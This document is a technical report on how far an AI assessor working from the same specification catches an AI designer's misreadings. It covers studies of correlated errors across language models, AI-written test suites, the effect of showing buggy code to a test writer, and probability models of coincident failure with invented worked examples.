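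Multiple-choice tests probably exaggerate how often models that get a question wrong give the same answer, because they offer every model the same few wrong answers, often including a tempting one. A designer who writes a program can go wrong in many more ways. But the options also give a model that does not know the answer a chance of guessing it. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave models the same 79 graduate-level science questions with and without the answer options. The number of questions that every model got wrong was ten without the options and zero with them.

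Chen found similar gaps elsewhere. On a set of 330 mathematics problems, 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all failed the same 17 (5%). On a set of 63 difficult programming problems, 18 models all failed the same 5 (8%). The models may have made different mistakes, so an assessor could still have disagreed with the designer, but no assessor from these pools would have had the right answer.

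### What switching to another company's model buys

Chen also compared the errors of 15 models from nine providers. On a mixed set of questions, the correlation between two models' errors was 0.53 for models from the same provider and 0.46 for models from different providers. On a harder set, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.38.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why a drop of this size is worth so little. They consider two models that judge whether claims are true. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then both accept the same false claim at the rate

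p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the rate of shared errors if the models' errors were independent, and the second is the extra overlap due to correlation. Suppose each model wrongly accepts 20% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8% of them. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but using an assessor that wrongly accepts 10% of false claims reduces it to 6.3%. In this example, the client gains more from a more accurate assessor than from one whose errors are less correlated with the designer's.

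The measured benefit of pairing models from different families was even smaller. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 openly available models from five families, using simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing across families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both models accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other type, that rate rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a client's choice of the two models matters far more than whether they belong to the same family.

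Using different models looks better than using the same model twice. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write programs for 224 programming-contest problems. A vote among three programs by the same model achieved 27% of the reliability gain expected if failures were independent, compared with 44% when the programs came from a mix of models. Using different prompts made almost no difference. So a client should avoid having a model check its own work, but should not expect much extra benefit from choosing a checker made by a different company.

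A client can also measure how alike two models are. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compressed them in pairs, as a computer compresses files, because responses that share patterns compress better together. After correcting for length and for which characters appeared, they found that models with less in common shared fewer wrong answers on all ten sets of test questions.

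The link was modest, with an average rank correlation of −0.22. When Tieman and Markou used it to choose groups of five models, a majority vote gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups. The method's advantage is that choosing the models doesn't require knowing any correct answers. But all these tests had fixed answers, and nobody has shown that the method would find an assessor that reads requirements differently.

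### Whether better models share more errors

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies and had different architectures. On HELM, a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy was associated with about five percentage points more agreement when both were wrong. This suggests that progress may not solve the problem, since as models improve, designer and assessor would share a larger proportion of their remaining errors.

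An experiment by Nogueira and colleagues appears to show the opposite, because the strongest models' failures overlapped least with those of other models. The weaker models shared simple faults that the strongest avoided. On one problem, for example, 254 programs were too slow for large inputs. Four models wrote 209 of these, and the strongest models wrote none.

These results are compatible because the two studies measured different things. Kim and colleagues checked whether two models gave the same wrong answer to questions that both had missed. Nogueira and colleagues checked whether programs failed the same tests. As models improve, they stop making easy errors, so they fail together less often. The questions they still miss are likely to have an especially tempting wrong answer, which the models will tend to share. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not account for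 how hard each question is or how close a wrong answer is to the right one.

A stronger assessor should therefore share fewer of a designer's errors overall, even if the errors that remain are harder to eliminate. This conclusion is tentative because Nogueira and colleagues did not test the largest models, and most of the models in Kim and colleagues' data are now well behind the best. Chen's results, which include leading models from mid-2026, show that all of them still fail on some of the same problems.

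### Ambiguous requirements drive models apart, up to a point

Although models share many errors, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Clarity Is Not Assumed* that ambiguity made models' programs differ more. To create Orchid, a set of ambiguous programming tasks, they used an AI model to rewrite each of 1,304 clear tasks in four ambiguous ways, keeping the original meaning as one possible reading. One Orchid requirement asks for a program that removes "duplicate occurrences" from a list. Given 1, 2, 2, 3, the program could keep one 2 and return 1, 2, 3, or drop both and return 1, 3.

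The six models are old: GPT-4 (released in March 2023), Code Llama 34B (August 2023), Claude 3.5 (June 2024), Qwen2.5-Coder 32B (September 2024), DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025). A client choosing an assessor in late 2026 would probably not consider any of them.

Each model wrote five programs for every requirement, and Yang, Hu and colleagues counted two programs as conflicting if one passed a test that the other failed. They report conflict rates for all the models except DeepSeek-R1. Across the five models together, ambiguity raised the rate from 31% to 36% on 164 tasks from the HumanEval benchmark. It raised the rate from 51% to 57% on 164 tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark, and from 54% to 59% on the remaining 976 BigCodeBench tasks.

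These increases are small, and the starting points were already high. Programs conflict even when the requirement is clear, because ordinary bugs make one fail where another passes. Part of the increase on BigCodeBench may come from a separate problem with GPT-4 rather than from ambiguity. GPT-4's success rate there fell by about 30 percentage points whichever kind of ambiguity the researchers introduced, while no other model lost much more than ten. A drop that large would have made its programs conflict with the others' more often.

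Ambiguity also had a larger effect within some models than between them. On the HumanEval tasks, two programs by GPT-4 conflicted 14% of the time when the requirement was clear and 28% when it was ambiguous. For Qwen2.5-Coder, the rate rose from 6% to 22%. A client can therefore get some of the variety it hopes for from a second company by running one model several times.

The conflict rate cannot show whether models misread a requirement in the same way, because it compares only which tests their programs pass and fail. Two programs that fail the same tests count as agreeing even if the models misread the requirement differently. Some ambiguities in Orchid would also probably mislead every reader. One requirement asks for "the product of the digits" of a number, when the original task was to multiply only the odd digits. For 3526 the intended answer is 15, but almost anyone would multiply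 all the digits and get 180. A second model would probably do the same, and the two programs would not conflict.

Models from different makers sometimes read a requirement differently. *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* (Sharifloo, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in which a program had to go through all the addresses in a computer network. Claude Sonnet 4 followed the usual networking convention and skipped two special addresses, while Llama 3.3 took the instruction literally and included them. The tests expected the literal reading. If either model had assessed the other's program, their disagreement would have shown that someone needed to decide which reading was intended.

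### How both findings can hold

Kim and colleagues counted only cases in which both models were wrong, whereas Yang, Hu and colleagues counted conflicts among all the programs. The same pair of models can score high on both measures. Imagine a designer and an assessor who each interpret 100 ambiguous requirements:

- On 50 requirements, both choose the intended reading.
- On 30, only one of them does (the designer on 15 and the assessor on 15).
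- On 20, both are wrong, and on 12 of these they make the same misreading.

In this invented example, the designer and the assessor agree 60% of the time when both are wrong, as the models on HELM did, so their disagreement on 38 of the 100 requirements is less reassuring than it looks. The client also needs to know what share of the designer's misreadings the assessor repeats. Here the designer misreads 35 requirements and the assessor repeats 12 of those misreadings, or 34%. None of the studies measures that share for ambiguous requirements.

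### The missing measurement

No study found so far isolates shared misreadings from other shared errors. Nogueira and colleagues used contest problems because these have precise specifications with a single correct behaviour. The models' programs still failed together far more often than chance predicts. Failures overlapped significantly in about 66% of pairs on ordinary tests, and the overlap was stronger on tests of extreme cases. The researchers also inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand and found that even programs with different patterns of failure often had the same underlying fault. The study shows that models can share errors when the requirements are unambiguous, but it does not measure how many more they would share if the requirements were ambiguous.

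Sharifloo and colleagues came closest to observing a shared misreading directly. They gave six models from different makers 865 programming tasks and examined the 114 that all six failed. In 45 of these, they found models treating the task as a different type of problem from the one described. One task was to decide whether a string of square brackets contains a complete pair nested inside another. All six models treated it as the familiar exercise of checking whether brackets balance, and their programs reported nesting too soon. Such a program can accept `[[]`, whose outer pair is never closed.

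Any of the six models would probably have approved another's program for that task. But Sharifloo and colleagues describe the models' behaviour in detail for only a few tasks, so the 45 cannot serve as a count of identical misreadings. Some of the other task descriptions left out details that hidden tests required, such as a file's column names, but the researchers did not count how often the models filled such a gap in the same way.

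To settle the question, a study would give models from several makers a clear and an ambiguous version of each requirement and record which reading each program followed. Failures on the clear version would show how many errors the models share even without ambiguous wording, and the increase in shared errors on the ambiguous version would show how many come from the wording. Orchid already has the paired requirements, and Yang, Hu and colleagues have published the models' raw outputs. Someone could rerun those programs and compare what they return, not only which tests they pass, but the results would cover only models from 2023 to 2025.

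## What an AI assessor working from the same specification catches and misses

An AI assessor can read the design and judge it, write and run tests, or write run-time checks, which are conditions built into a program that raise an alarm if they fail while it runs. All three require an understanding of what the program should do. An assessor that has only the specification gets this from its own reading of the text.

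The dialysis machine's specification gives two different air limits for a blood flow of exactly 200 mL/min. An assessor that gives a verdict compares the code with whichever limit it has assumed, and may never mention that there was a choice. A tester has to write down an expected result, such as "stops with 0.25 mL of air". A run-time check needs a formula for the limit, and the formula must put 200 in one band or the other. The reading also affects which tests an assessor writes, because one that doesn't notice the overlap has no particular reason to try a flow of 200.

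Tests and run-time checks are easier to audit than verdicts. Someone who knows what the machine is for can spot a wrong entry in a list of expected results, but a bare "yes" gives them nothing to check.

### Verdicts on finished code

*Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (Jin and Chen, 2025) tested whether models recognize correct code. For each of more than 700 small Python problems from three benchmarks, the model received a description and a correct solution and had to say whether the code met the requirement. With a longer prompt, it also had to explain its answer and, if the answer was no, supply a corrected program.

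The table gives the share of correct programs that each model wrongly rejected, first with the short prompt and then with the long one.

| | HumanEval | MBPP | QuixBugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48% → 89% | 36% → 69% | 38% → 70% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41% → 47% | 34% → 39% | 28% → 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22% → 33% | 43% → 45% | 20% → 25% |

Jin and Chen attribute the false rejections to the request for a correction, which leads the model to treat the code as broken. A different prompt told the model to summarize what the program should do, describe what the code does, and then compare the two point by point. This prompt cut GPT-4o's false rejection rate on HumanEval from 48% to 15%, but it made Gemini slightly worse on MBPP.

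All the programs in this experiment were correct, so a model that approved everything would have had a perfect score. The experiment therefore did not measure how many wrong programs the models would have approved. The models are also old by now. The results do show that an AI assessor can wrongly reject programs very often, and that the wording of the request can nearly double the error rate.

### Test suites written from a specification

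There is much better evidence about tests. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents the specifications of 165 open-source command-line programs and asked them to write a complete test suite for each program without seeing it. The specifications were typically about 5,600 words long.

The researchers ran every suite on the original program and on its mutants, which are copies that each break one requirement. Each program had 74 mutants on average. A test is valid if the original program passes it, and a suite exposes a mutant if the mutant fails at least one of the suite's valid tests. The agents also wrote their own programs from the same specifications, and the last column shows how many of the reference tests those programs passed.

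| Model | Valid tests | Mutants exposed | Reference tests passed by its own programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96% | 56% | 92% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94% | 50% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88% | 38% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94% | 38% | 87% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 78% | 29% | 67% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74% | 19% | 65% |

Even the best agent missed more than 40% of the broken requirements. Misreadings explain little of this. Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with Sol and let it run the original program while it wrote its tests, so it could look up the correct behavior for any input. The share of its tests that were valid rose from 94% to 98%, but the share of mutants it exposed rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%.

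Sol mostly failed to try the inputs that would have exposed the mutants. In one specification, a search command accepts several files, and one of the mutants ignores the second file. Sol tested the command with only one file. Opus tried two and exposed the mutant. But Opus missed another mutant, which produced a script for the wrong command shell. Opus had requested the right kind of script, then checked only that the result was long and mentioned the program's commands.

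*LLM2Alloy* (Rashid, 2026) describes a similar miss with a real fault. The software library Flipper accepts duplicate flag names, although its documentation says names must be unique. A model wrote tests from that documentation three times, and none of the three sets caught the fault.

Using several assessors helped a little. Opus alone exposed 54% of all the mutants, and Opus, Sol and Gemini together exposed 59%.

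These results are for unusually clear specifications. Egashira and colleagues had revised each one until it caused fewer than 5% of the test failures. For 30 of the programs, they then gave Sol the developers' own documentation instead. The share of mutants it exposed fell from 25.5% to 4.0%, and valid tests fell from 87% to 75%. The rate of failures per test that they attributed to missing or ambiguous information tripled. With ordinary documentation, then, an assessor misses more because the text omits many requirements, and it also misreads more.

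A test suite can reject a correct program even when most of its tests are valid. If 95% of the tests in a suite of 700 are valid, the other 35 fail a correct program. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) evaluates whole suites rather than individual tests. Suites that four models wrote from the specification alone passed a correct program by human developers only 30% to 56% of the time.

The same suites failed wrong programs between 13% and 84% of the time, depending on the model. Claude Fable 5's suites had the lowest rate, yet they passed the correct program only 56% of the time. This would happen if the suites contained the same misreadings as the wrong programs. That is quite possible here, because the 13% figure covers only repositories where Fable 5 had itself produced a wrong program. But there were only seven such repositories, and the 95% interval runs from 1% to 29%.

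### Cases the specification leaves out

In *DevIntent*, Haing, Vidra and Setty (2026) studied what happens when a specification omits requirements. They deleted one or more requirements from each of 49 programming problem descriptions and turned the deleted requirements into hidden tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each wrote five programs per problem from the shortened description and one visible test.

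More than 92% of the programs passed the visible test, but an average of 54.5% of Sonnet's passing programs and 63.5% of GPT-4.1's failed at least one hidden test.

One shortened description says "Return the unique elements in a list," but the original required them in ascending order. The visible test uses the list −2, 4, 4, 6, 6, which is already in order, so a program that doesn't sort still passes. The hidden test uses −2, 0, 5, 3, 5, 0, 3, for which such a program can return −2, 0, 5, 3 instead of −2, 0, 3, 5. All the programs that passed the visible test failed the hidden one.

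On 45 of the 47 problems for which Sonnet wrote a program that passed the visible test, either all such programs broke a hidden requirement or none did. The same was true of GPT-4.1 on 42 of 46 problems. If the first program broke a hidden requirement, a client who ran the same model again as an assessor would therefore seldom get a program that met it, and so would seldom learn that the requirement was missing.

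Sometimes an omission does no harm because the usual solution happens to give what the customer wanted. Another description asks for the prime factors of a number and also leaves out that they should be in ascending order. Every program got the order right because the ordinary method finds the smallest factors first.

The rates are not a reliable guide to real specifications, because Haing and colleagues chose what to delete, and nobody could have guessed some of the deleted requirements. In one problem, the program had to sort a list in descending order if its first and last elements added up to an even number. An assessor given a description that only asks for a sorted list could at best point out that the sort direction is missing.

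### Why an assessor should not see the design first

A language model generates each piece of text based on everything already in its input. If the input includes the designer's program, the model is more likely to write a test that expects the answer the program gives. The assessor may then adopt the designer's misreading even if it would not have made that mistake on its own.

Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, call a test "misguided" if the faulty program passes it and the corrected program fails it. Their example is a Java method that compares two pieces of text. It should return true for "abc" and "abc" even if Java stores them as different types of object, but the faulty version returned false when the types differed. A model that saw the faulty code wrote a test that expected false. When the researchers replaced the code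 with a description of the method's purpose, the model wrote a test that expected true, which caught the fault.

Zhao and colleagues then tested 11 models on 318 methods from real Java projects. The models wrote more misguided tests, and fewer tests that exposed the fault, when given the faulty code than when given the corrected code. Adding a description next to the code was not enough, and the researchers had to remove the code.

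In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured how much this reduces fault detection. They had five models, including GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, write programs for three sets of Python tasks, and kept one faulty program per task. Each model then wrote tests. A test counted as catching a fault only if the faulty program failed it and the correct program passed it.

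The models caught about 25% of the faults when they wrote the tests in a fresh session from the task description alone, but about 14% when they wrote the tests in a conversation that already contained the faulty program. All five models did worse in the second case.

In a related comparison, detection fell by 13 percentage points when the models worked in a fresh session but saw the code as well as the description. Removing the description lowered it by only two more points, so the models apparently made little use of the description once they had the code. The effect persisted when prompts told the models to reason step by step or verify their own tests, and working without the code remained an advantage when the description was vaguer.

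The loss seems to come from wrong expected results. Tests written from the description alone often triggered the faulty behaviour less than the other tests did, but they caught more faults. The other tests must often have triggered the fault but expected the faulty answer. This is an inference, because Konstantinou and colleagues did not check the expected results directly, but the numbers are hard to explain otherwise.

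A common measure of test quality, the share of the program's lines that the tests run, would not have revealed the problem. It averaged at least 95% for every model, both in the fresh sessions and in the conversations that contained the faulty program.

Even in fresh sessions, the models missed three-quarters of the faults, partly because the researchers had picked the hardest fault to detect for each task. But the same model had written both the program and the tests, so some of the misses were probably shared misreadings.

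It is unclear whether hiding the code from an AI assessor causes more false alarms. *Quality Assessment of Python Tests Generated by Large Language Models* (Alves, Rocha and colleagues, 2025) compared tests that three models wrote for correct programs, working from either the description or the code. Of the 151 errors in the tests, 64% were failed assertions, which are usually a sign of a wrong expected result. GPT-4o made fewer errors when it worked from the description, while Amazon Q made more.

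### Tests by the designer's own model

*Coding Triangle* (2025) reports that models' programs scored up to 40% higher on tests the same model had written than on the real tests. The gap was at most 5% when the model supplied only random inputs and a correct solution supplied the expected outputs. The two sets of tests used different inputs, which may explain some of the difference, but the programs seem to have scored higher mainly because the models wrote the same wrong answers into their tests as expected outputs. The models' tests still caught some of the programs' errors.

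The most direct comparison, in *Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), only partly supports having another model write the tests. The study used small programs affected by an upgrade, such as a new version of Python that changes a result without raising an error. Four models chose repairs for 52 of these programs. Each model had written test inputs beforehand from the release note, the published list of changes.

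The table shows how many of each model's wrong repairs passed its own tests, and how many passed tests written by GPT-5.6 Luna, the strongest of the four models.

| Model that made the repair | Passed its own tests | Passed Luna's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 33% | 17% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 34% | 8% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 33% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4% | 4% |

Luna tested its own work well, and the weaker models often produced no usable tests at all, so the first three rows may not mean that models are bad at testing their own work. On the 21 programs for which every model had tests, a model's own tests let through 16% of its wrong repairs on average, and another model's tests let through 19%. The tester's ability seems to have mattered more here than its independence, though Chen and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis because each model made only 30 to 70 wrong repairs on those programs.

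This experiment also left out the most dangerous way for a misreading to enter a test, which is through the expected outputs. The models chose only the inputs, and the researchers got the expected outputs by running the old program on the old software, so a model could overlook an important input but could not supply a wrong expected output. The result therefore does not justify letting a model decide what its own program should output.

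One part of the experiment did depend on how the models interpreted the requirements. Luna had to mark whether the old output for each input was still required after the upgrade. With up to three of Luna's inputs per program, 7% of all possible wrong repairs passed. When Chen and colleagues dropped the inputs for which Luna had marked the old output as no longer required, 16% passed. Luna had often misjudged the inputs that revealed what the upgrade had changed.

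### Checks that 24 students wrote before and after seeing the code

An older experiment with people seems at first to contradict the advice to hide the design. In *The Use of Self Checks and Voting in Software Error Detection* (1990), Leveson, Cha, Knight and Shimeall hired 24 graduate students to write run-time checks for launch interceptor programs. Each student first wrote checks from the specification alone, then read the code of an existing program and added more checks.

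The checks from the specification were less effective alone than combined with the checks from the code. The students differed greatly in how well they wrote checks. Some checks could have caught a fault but were in the wrong place in the program, and many raised false alarms. Still, the students' checks revealed faults that researchers had missed when they compared the outputs of 28 versions on a million random inputs. The comparison used only final outputs, while a check inside the program can also catch an intermediate error that never affects the output.

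The order of work probably explains why the code helped the students and hurt the AI models. The students settled on a reading of the specification before they saw anyone else's, then got ideas for additional checks from the code. The models that were given code had it from the start. The type of fault may also matter. Most known faults in the interceptor programs were mistakes in geometry and numerical precision, which a reader can often find in the code without considering what the customer meant.

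A client could have AI work in the same order as the students. One session would write the expected results from the specification, and the client would save them. A later session could read the code and suggest more inputs or intermediate results to check, but would not be allowed to change the saved results. None of the AI experiments tested this arrangement, so we don't know whether it would help.

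### Deciding what is at fault

When a test fails, the design may be wrong, the test may be wrong, or the specification may not determine which is right. To build their benchmark, Egashira and colleagues had an AI model sort thousands of such failures using a set of categories. The table adapts those categories to an ordinary project.

| At fault | When this applies | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The specification settles the behaviour, and the program does something else | Correct the program |
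| Assessment | The test expects something that does not follow from the specification | Correct the test |
| Specification, incomplete or ambiguous | The text is silent or allows both behaviours | Get a clarification |
| Specification, contradictory or wrong | Someone can quote a sentence that conflicts with another sentence or with what the customer wants | Get a clarification and correct the text |
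| Environment | The test never reached the program, or failed because of something like a missing network connection | Repair the set-up and run the test again |
| Unknown | The evidence does not decide the matter | Have a person review it |

The rules for evidence are worth copying. The model had to judge each failure separately, even when several came from the same file. To call the specification contradictory, it had to quote the offending sentence word for word. A program rejected the verdict if that sentence was not in the specification, so the model could not support its view with an invented or altered quotation.

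Another of their rules is risky outside a benchmark. If the most natural interpretation of the text would have given the right behaviour, they blamed the program or the test, even where the text did not state that behaviour. They could do this because they had the original program to show what was right. In a real project, whoever decides which interpretation is natural is another reader of the same text, and a misreading can seem natural, as it did to the engineers who misread the water-tank rule.

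For a real project, the procedure could be:

1. Run the failing input again to rule out problems with timing or the set-up.
2. Write down what the program did and what the test expected, and quote the sentence that supports each.
3. If the text settles the question, correct whichever of the two departs from it.
4. If it doesn't, ask the customer. Put the answer into the specification, then correct the program or the test.
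5. Run all the tests again, because one fault can hide another.

The specification's bands "0 to 200" and "200 to 400" both include a flow of 200 mL/min. If a machine stops at that flow with 0.25 mL of air, its designer can quote the first band, and an assessor who expects it to keep pumping can quote the second. Both quotations are accurate, so the specification is at fault and the customer has to decide. An interceptor program that computes the wrong circle belongs to the third step, because its specification determines the correct answer.

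At the third step, a designer and an assessor are tempted to settle their disagreement between themselves. If both are AI systems, one may persuade the other without anyone having learned what the customer meant. It is safer to require a quotation that a third party can check.

### Examining every discrepancy or trusting the majority

With three or more versions or assessors, deciding by majority vote saves work but discards some of the most useful disagreements. If the designer and one of two assessors put 200 mL/min in the wrong band, they outvote the other assessor and the design passes. If all three give different answers, there is no majority and the vote again identifies no fault. Someone who examined every discrepancy would have found the problem in both cases.

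Bishop compares experiments that used the two rules in back-to-back testing. A re-run of PODS, the reactor-protection project, used early versions of the three programs that still had many faults. The researchers analysed all three programs whenever any output differed, and they found 31 of 33 faults. In two other experiments, a fault counted as found only if a majority outvoted the faulty program. One, using launch interceptor programs, found 18 of 27 faults, as many as more laborious methods did. The other found 123 of 270.

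The three experiments used different programs, so the rule alone cannot explain the results. The PODS researchers also tested again after removing each fault, which exposed faults that the removed ones had hidden. But Bishop's argument about the majority rule holds regardless of the numbers, because it follows from how voting works.

Examining everything takes time, especially if an AI assessor produces dozens of false alarms per suite, but some of that work is avoidable. Two correct programs can give slightly different numbers, and Bishop suggests borrowing acceptable tolerances from conventional engineering. In a reactor-protection system, for example, either decision is acceptable at the borderline, because new measurements arrive soon afterwards. A client can set such tolerances before testing starts. Setting them afterwards would be unwise, because the client could then choose a wide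 tolerance to hide a real disagreement.

The researchers found the two faults that the PODS re-run missed by comparing its final programs with the original project's final programs, which they had regarded as perfect. One was a small calculation error within the permitted tolerance. The other may not have been a fault, depending on which of two reasonable readings of the specification one chose.

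The same comparison showed that the "perfect" programs shared a fault caused by an incorrect acceptance test. An assessor's mistake can therefore spread to every design that has to satisfy the assessor, and the designs' agreement then looks like evidence that the test was right. When a correction makes a failing test pass, the record should include who confirmed the expected result and from what source.

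## Calculating what an assessor's approval is worth

An assessor's approval lowers the chance that a design is wrong, by an amount that depends on how often the assessor would have made the designer's mistake. Three probability models, each extending the one before, explain why assessors and designers make the same mistake much more often than they would by chance. The models were built for two programs running side by side. Replacing the second program with an assessor is this report's own step, and it needs some assumptions, which are given with the worked example below.

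### Some inputs are harder for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, imagine everyone who might write a program from a given specification. For any input x, θ(x) is the proportion of their programs that fail on x. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, call θ(x) the difficulty of x. If two of these people work in complete isolation, each of their programs fails on x with probability θ(x), so both fail with probability θ(x)².

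In use, nobody knows which input will come next. Averaging over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs, gives

P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term is the result for independent failures. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. It is never negative, so isolated programs fail together at least as often as they would if their failures were independent. Their failures are independent only if every input is equally hard.

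Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time rather than the 25% expected if they were independent. One coin landing tails makes it more likely that the condition favours tails. In the same way, one program's failure is a sign that the input is hard, which makes the other program more likely to fail.

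The effect is much larger when most inputs are easy and a few are hard. Littlewood and colleagues give an invented example with five inputs, one of which makes up 99% of use and never causes a failure. The average program fails 0.58% of the time, and the average pair fails together 0.37% of the time. If failures were independent, the pair would fail together only 0.0034% of the time.

### Different processes can weaken or reverse the effect

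Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the two programs come from different processes, such as different programming languages or test methods. Each process has its own difficulty function, θ_A(x) or θ_B(x), and

P(both fail) = (mean of θ_A)(mean of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both processes, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. Suppose the second coin's probabilities are reversed, to 0.6 under the first condition and 0.4 under the second. Both coins then land tails only 24% of the time, which is better than if they were independent.

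Counting on a negative correlation would be unwise. Littlewood and colleagues report that the correlation was positive in Knight and Leveson's data. It was negative in an experiment with deliberately planted errors, but they call that case contrived and see no way to justify assuming the same in a real project.

A very different process can also make the pair worse if it is much less reliable. Littlewood and Miller proved a safer rule, which Salako and Strigini (2013) extend in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*. If two programs from process α would fail together as often as two from process β, then one from each would fail together no more often than that. So a client with two AI models, and no reason to think that copies of one fail together more often than copies of the other, should have one design and the other assess. The rule does not quantify the benefit,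 and the correlations measured between AI models suggest that it is often small.

### The wording as a common influence

The models so far assume that the two developments are isolated. Salako and Strigini add common influences, which affect both developments and might have turned out differently. Their examples include the wording of the specification, its errors and any clarifications.

Let E be a common influence and e one of its possible values. θ_A(x | e) is the chance that process A produces a program that fails on x when the influence has the value e, and θ_A(x) is the average of this over all the values of E. θ_B is defined likewise for process B. The chance that both programs fail on x is then

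θ_AB(x) = θ_A(x)θ_B(x) + Cov_E[θ_A(x | E), θ_B(x | E)],

where Cov_E is the covariance as E varies while x stays the same. If the wordings that mislead one reader tend to mislead the other, the covariance is positive, and failures are dependent even on a single known input.

The calculation can treat the wording as random, even though it is already fixed, because the client does not know whether it misleads. Salako and Strigini let E represent this kind of uncertainty too.

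### An invented example

Suppose a requirement has one tempting wrong reading, and let x be an input for which the right and wrong readings give different outputs. E represents whether the requirement is misleading, which it is with probability 0.05. The designer and the assessor each misread the requirement with probability 0.6 if it is misleading and 0.01 if it is not. These numbers are invented.

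To treat the assessor as the second program, assume that it works out the expected result without seeing the design, tests the design on x, and passes it if the results match. Then

- each misreads the requirement with probability 0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0395
- both misread it with probability 0.05 × 0.6² + 0.95 × 0.01² = 0.0181
- if they erred independently, both would misread it with probability 0.0395² = 0.0016.

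The covariance, 0.0165, makes up the difference.

Of 1,000 such requirements, about 50 are misleading. The designer misreads 30 of these, and the assessor makes the same mistake on 18 of the 30. The designer also misreads nine or ten of the other 950, and the assessor catches nearly all of those. Overall, the assessor misses about 46% of the designer's misreadings, compared with 4% if their errors were independent.

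The designer and the assessor agree on 957 of the 1,000 requirements, so the assessor passes these, but both have misread 18 of them (1.9%). The designer misread 4.0% of all the requirements, so a pass roughly halves the risk of a misreading. If their errors were independent, a pass would cut the risk to 0.17%. The other 43 requirements lead to disputes, and the assessor is the one who is wrong in half of them.

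The correlation between the two parties' errors in this example is 0.44. This is not extreme, since Chen measured correlations of 0.38 to 0.53 between AI models on test questions.

An assessor would do worse than this if it never tried x, as often happens with AI-written tests. It could also do worse if it saw the design first, though Salako and Strigini have no general rule for cases where one team's work reaches the other. It would do better if there were several wrong readings. With two equally tempting ones, parties that both erred would choose the same one only half the time, and about 0.9% of requirements would be wrong without being detected, instead of 1.8%.

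### When a different assessor helps more than a clearer text

The table shows what happens if one thing in the example changes.

| Change | Designer misreads | Nobody notices | Share of designer's misreadings missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.95% | 1.81% | 46% |
| Only 1% of requirements are misleading | 1.59% | 0.37% | 23% |
| Assessor misreads 30% of misleading requirements, not 60% | 3.95% | 0.91% | 23% |
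| Assessor misreads 10% of misleading requirements | 3.95% | 0.31% | 8% |
| Assessor misreads 0.1% of the other requirements, not 1% | 3.95% | 1.80% | 46% |
| A second assessor like the first must also agree | 3.95% | 1.08% | 27% |

Almost all the silent failures come from misleading requirements, so their rate is close to 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6. Dividing any of these three numbers by five lowers the rate by nearly the same amount, so cutting misleading requirements from 5% to 1% helps about as much as finding an assessor that misreads 12% of them instead of 60%. Clearer text also reduces the designer's mistakes, which leaves fewer disputes to settle.

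A different assessor helps more than clarification when few of the misleading requirements are ambiguous. Suppose four-fifths of them are difficult instead, like the ones about fitting three points in a circle. Clarifying all the ambiguous ones would lower the rate of silent failures only from 1.81% to 1.45%. An assessor that misread 30% of the misleading requirements would lower it to 0.91%.

Making an assessor ten times more careful with ordinary requirements changes almost nothing about what its approval is worth. A high score on a benchmark of clearly worded tasks may therefore be a poor measure of how well a model would catch shared misreadings.

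Adding assessors of the same kind also helps little, since each one still misreads 60% of the misleading requirements. Deciding by majority vote would be worse. If each reader has a 60% chance of misreading a requirement, the majority is wrong 65% of the time with three readers and 68% with five. Eckhardt and Lee prove that, in general, a larger vote is more likely to be wrong on an input where more than half of all programs fail.

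The figure of 0.6 is itself an average, so it can hide some of the risk that comes from Eckhardt and Lee's variance. Suppose readers misread half of the misleading requirements 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time. The average is still 60%, but the designer and assessor now both misread 2.3% of all requirements, and the assessor misses 57% of the designer's misreadings.

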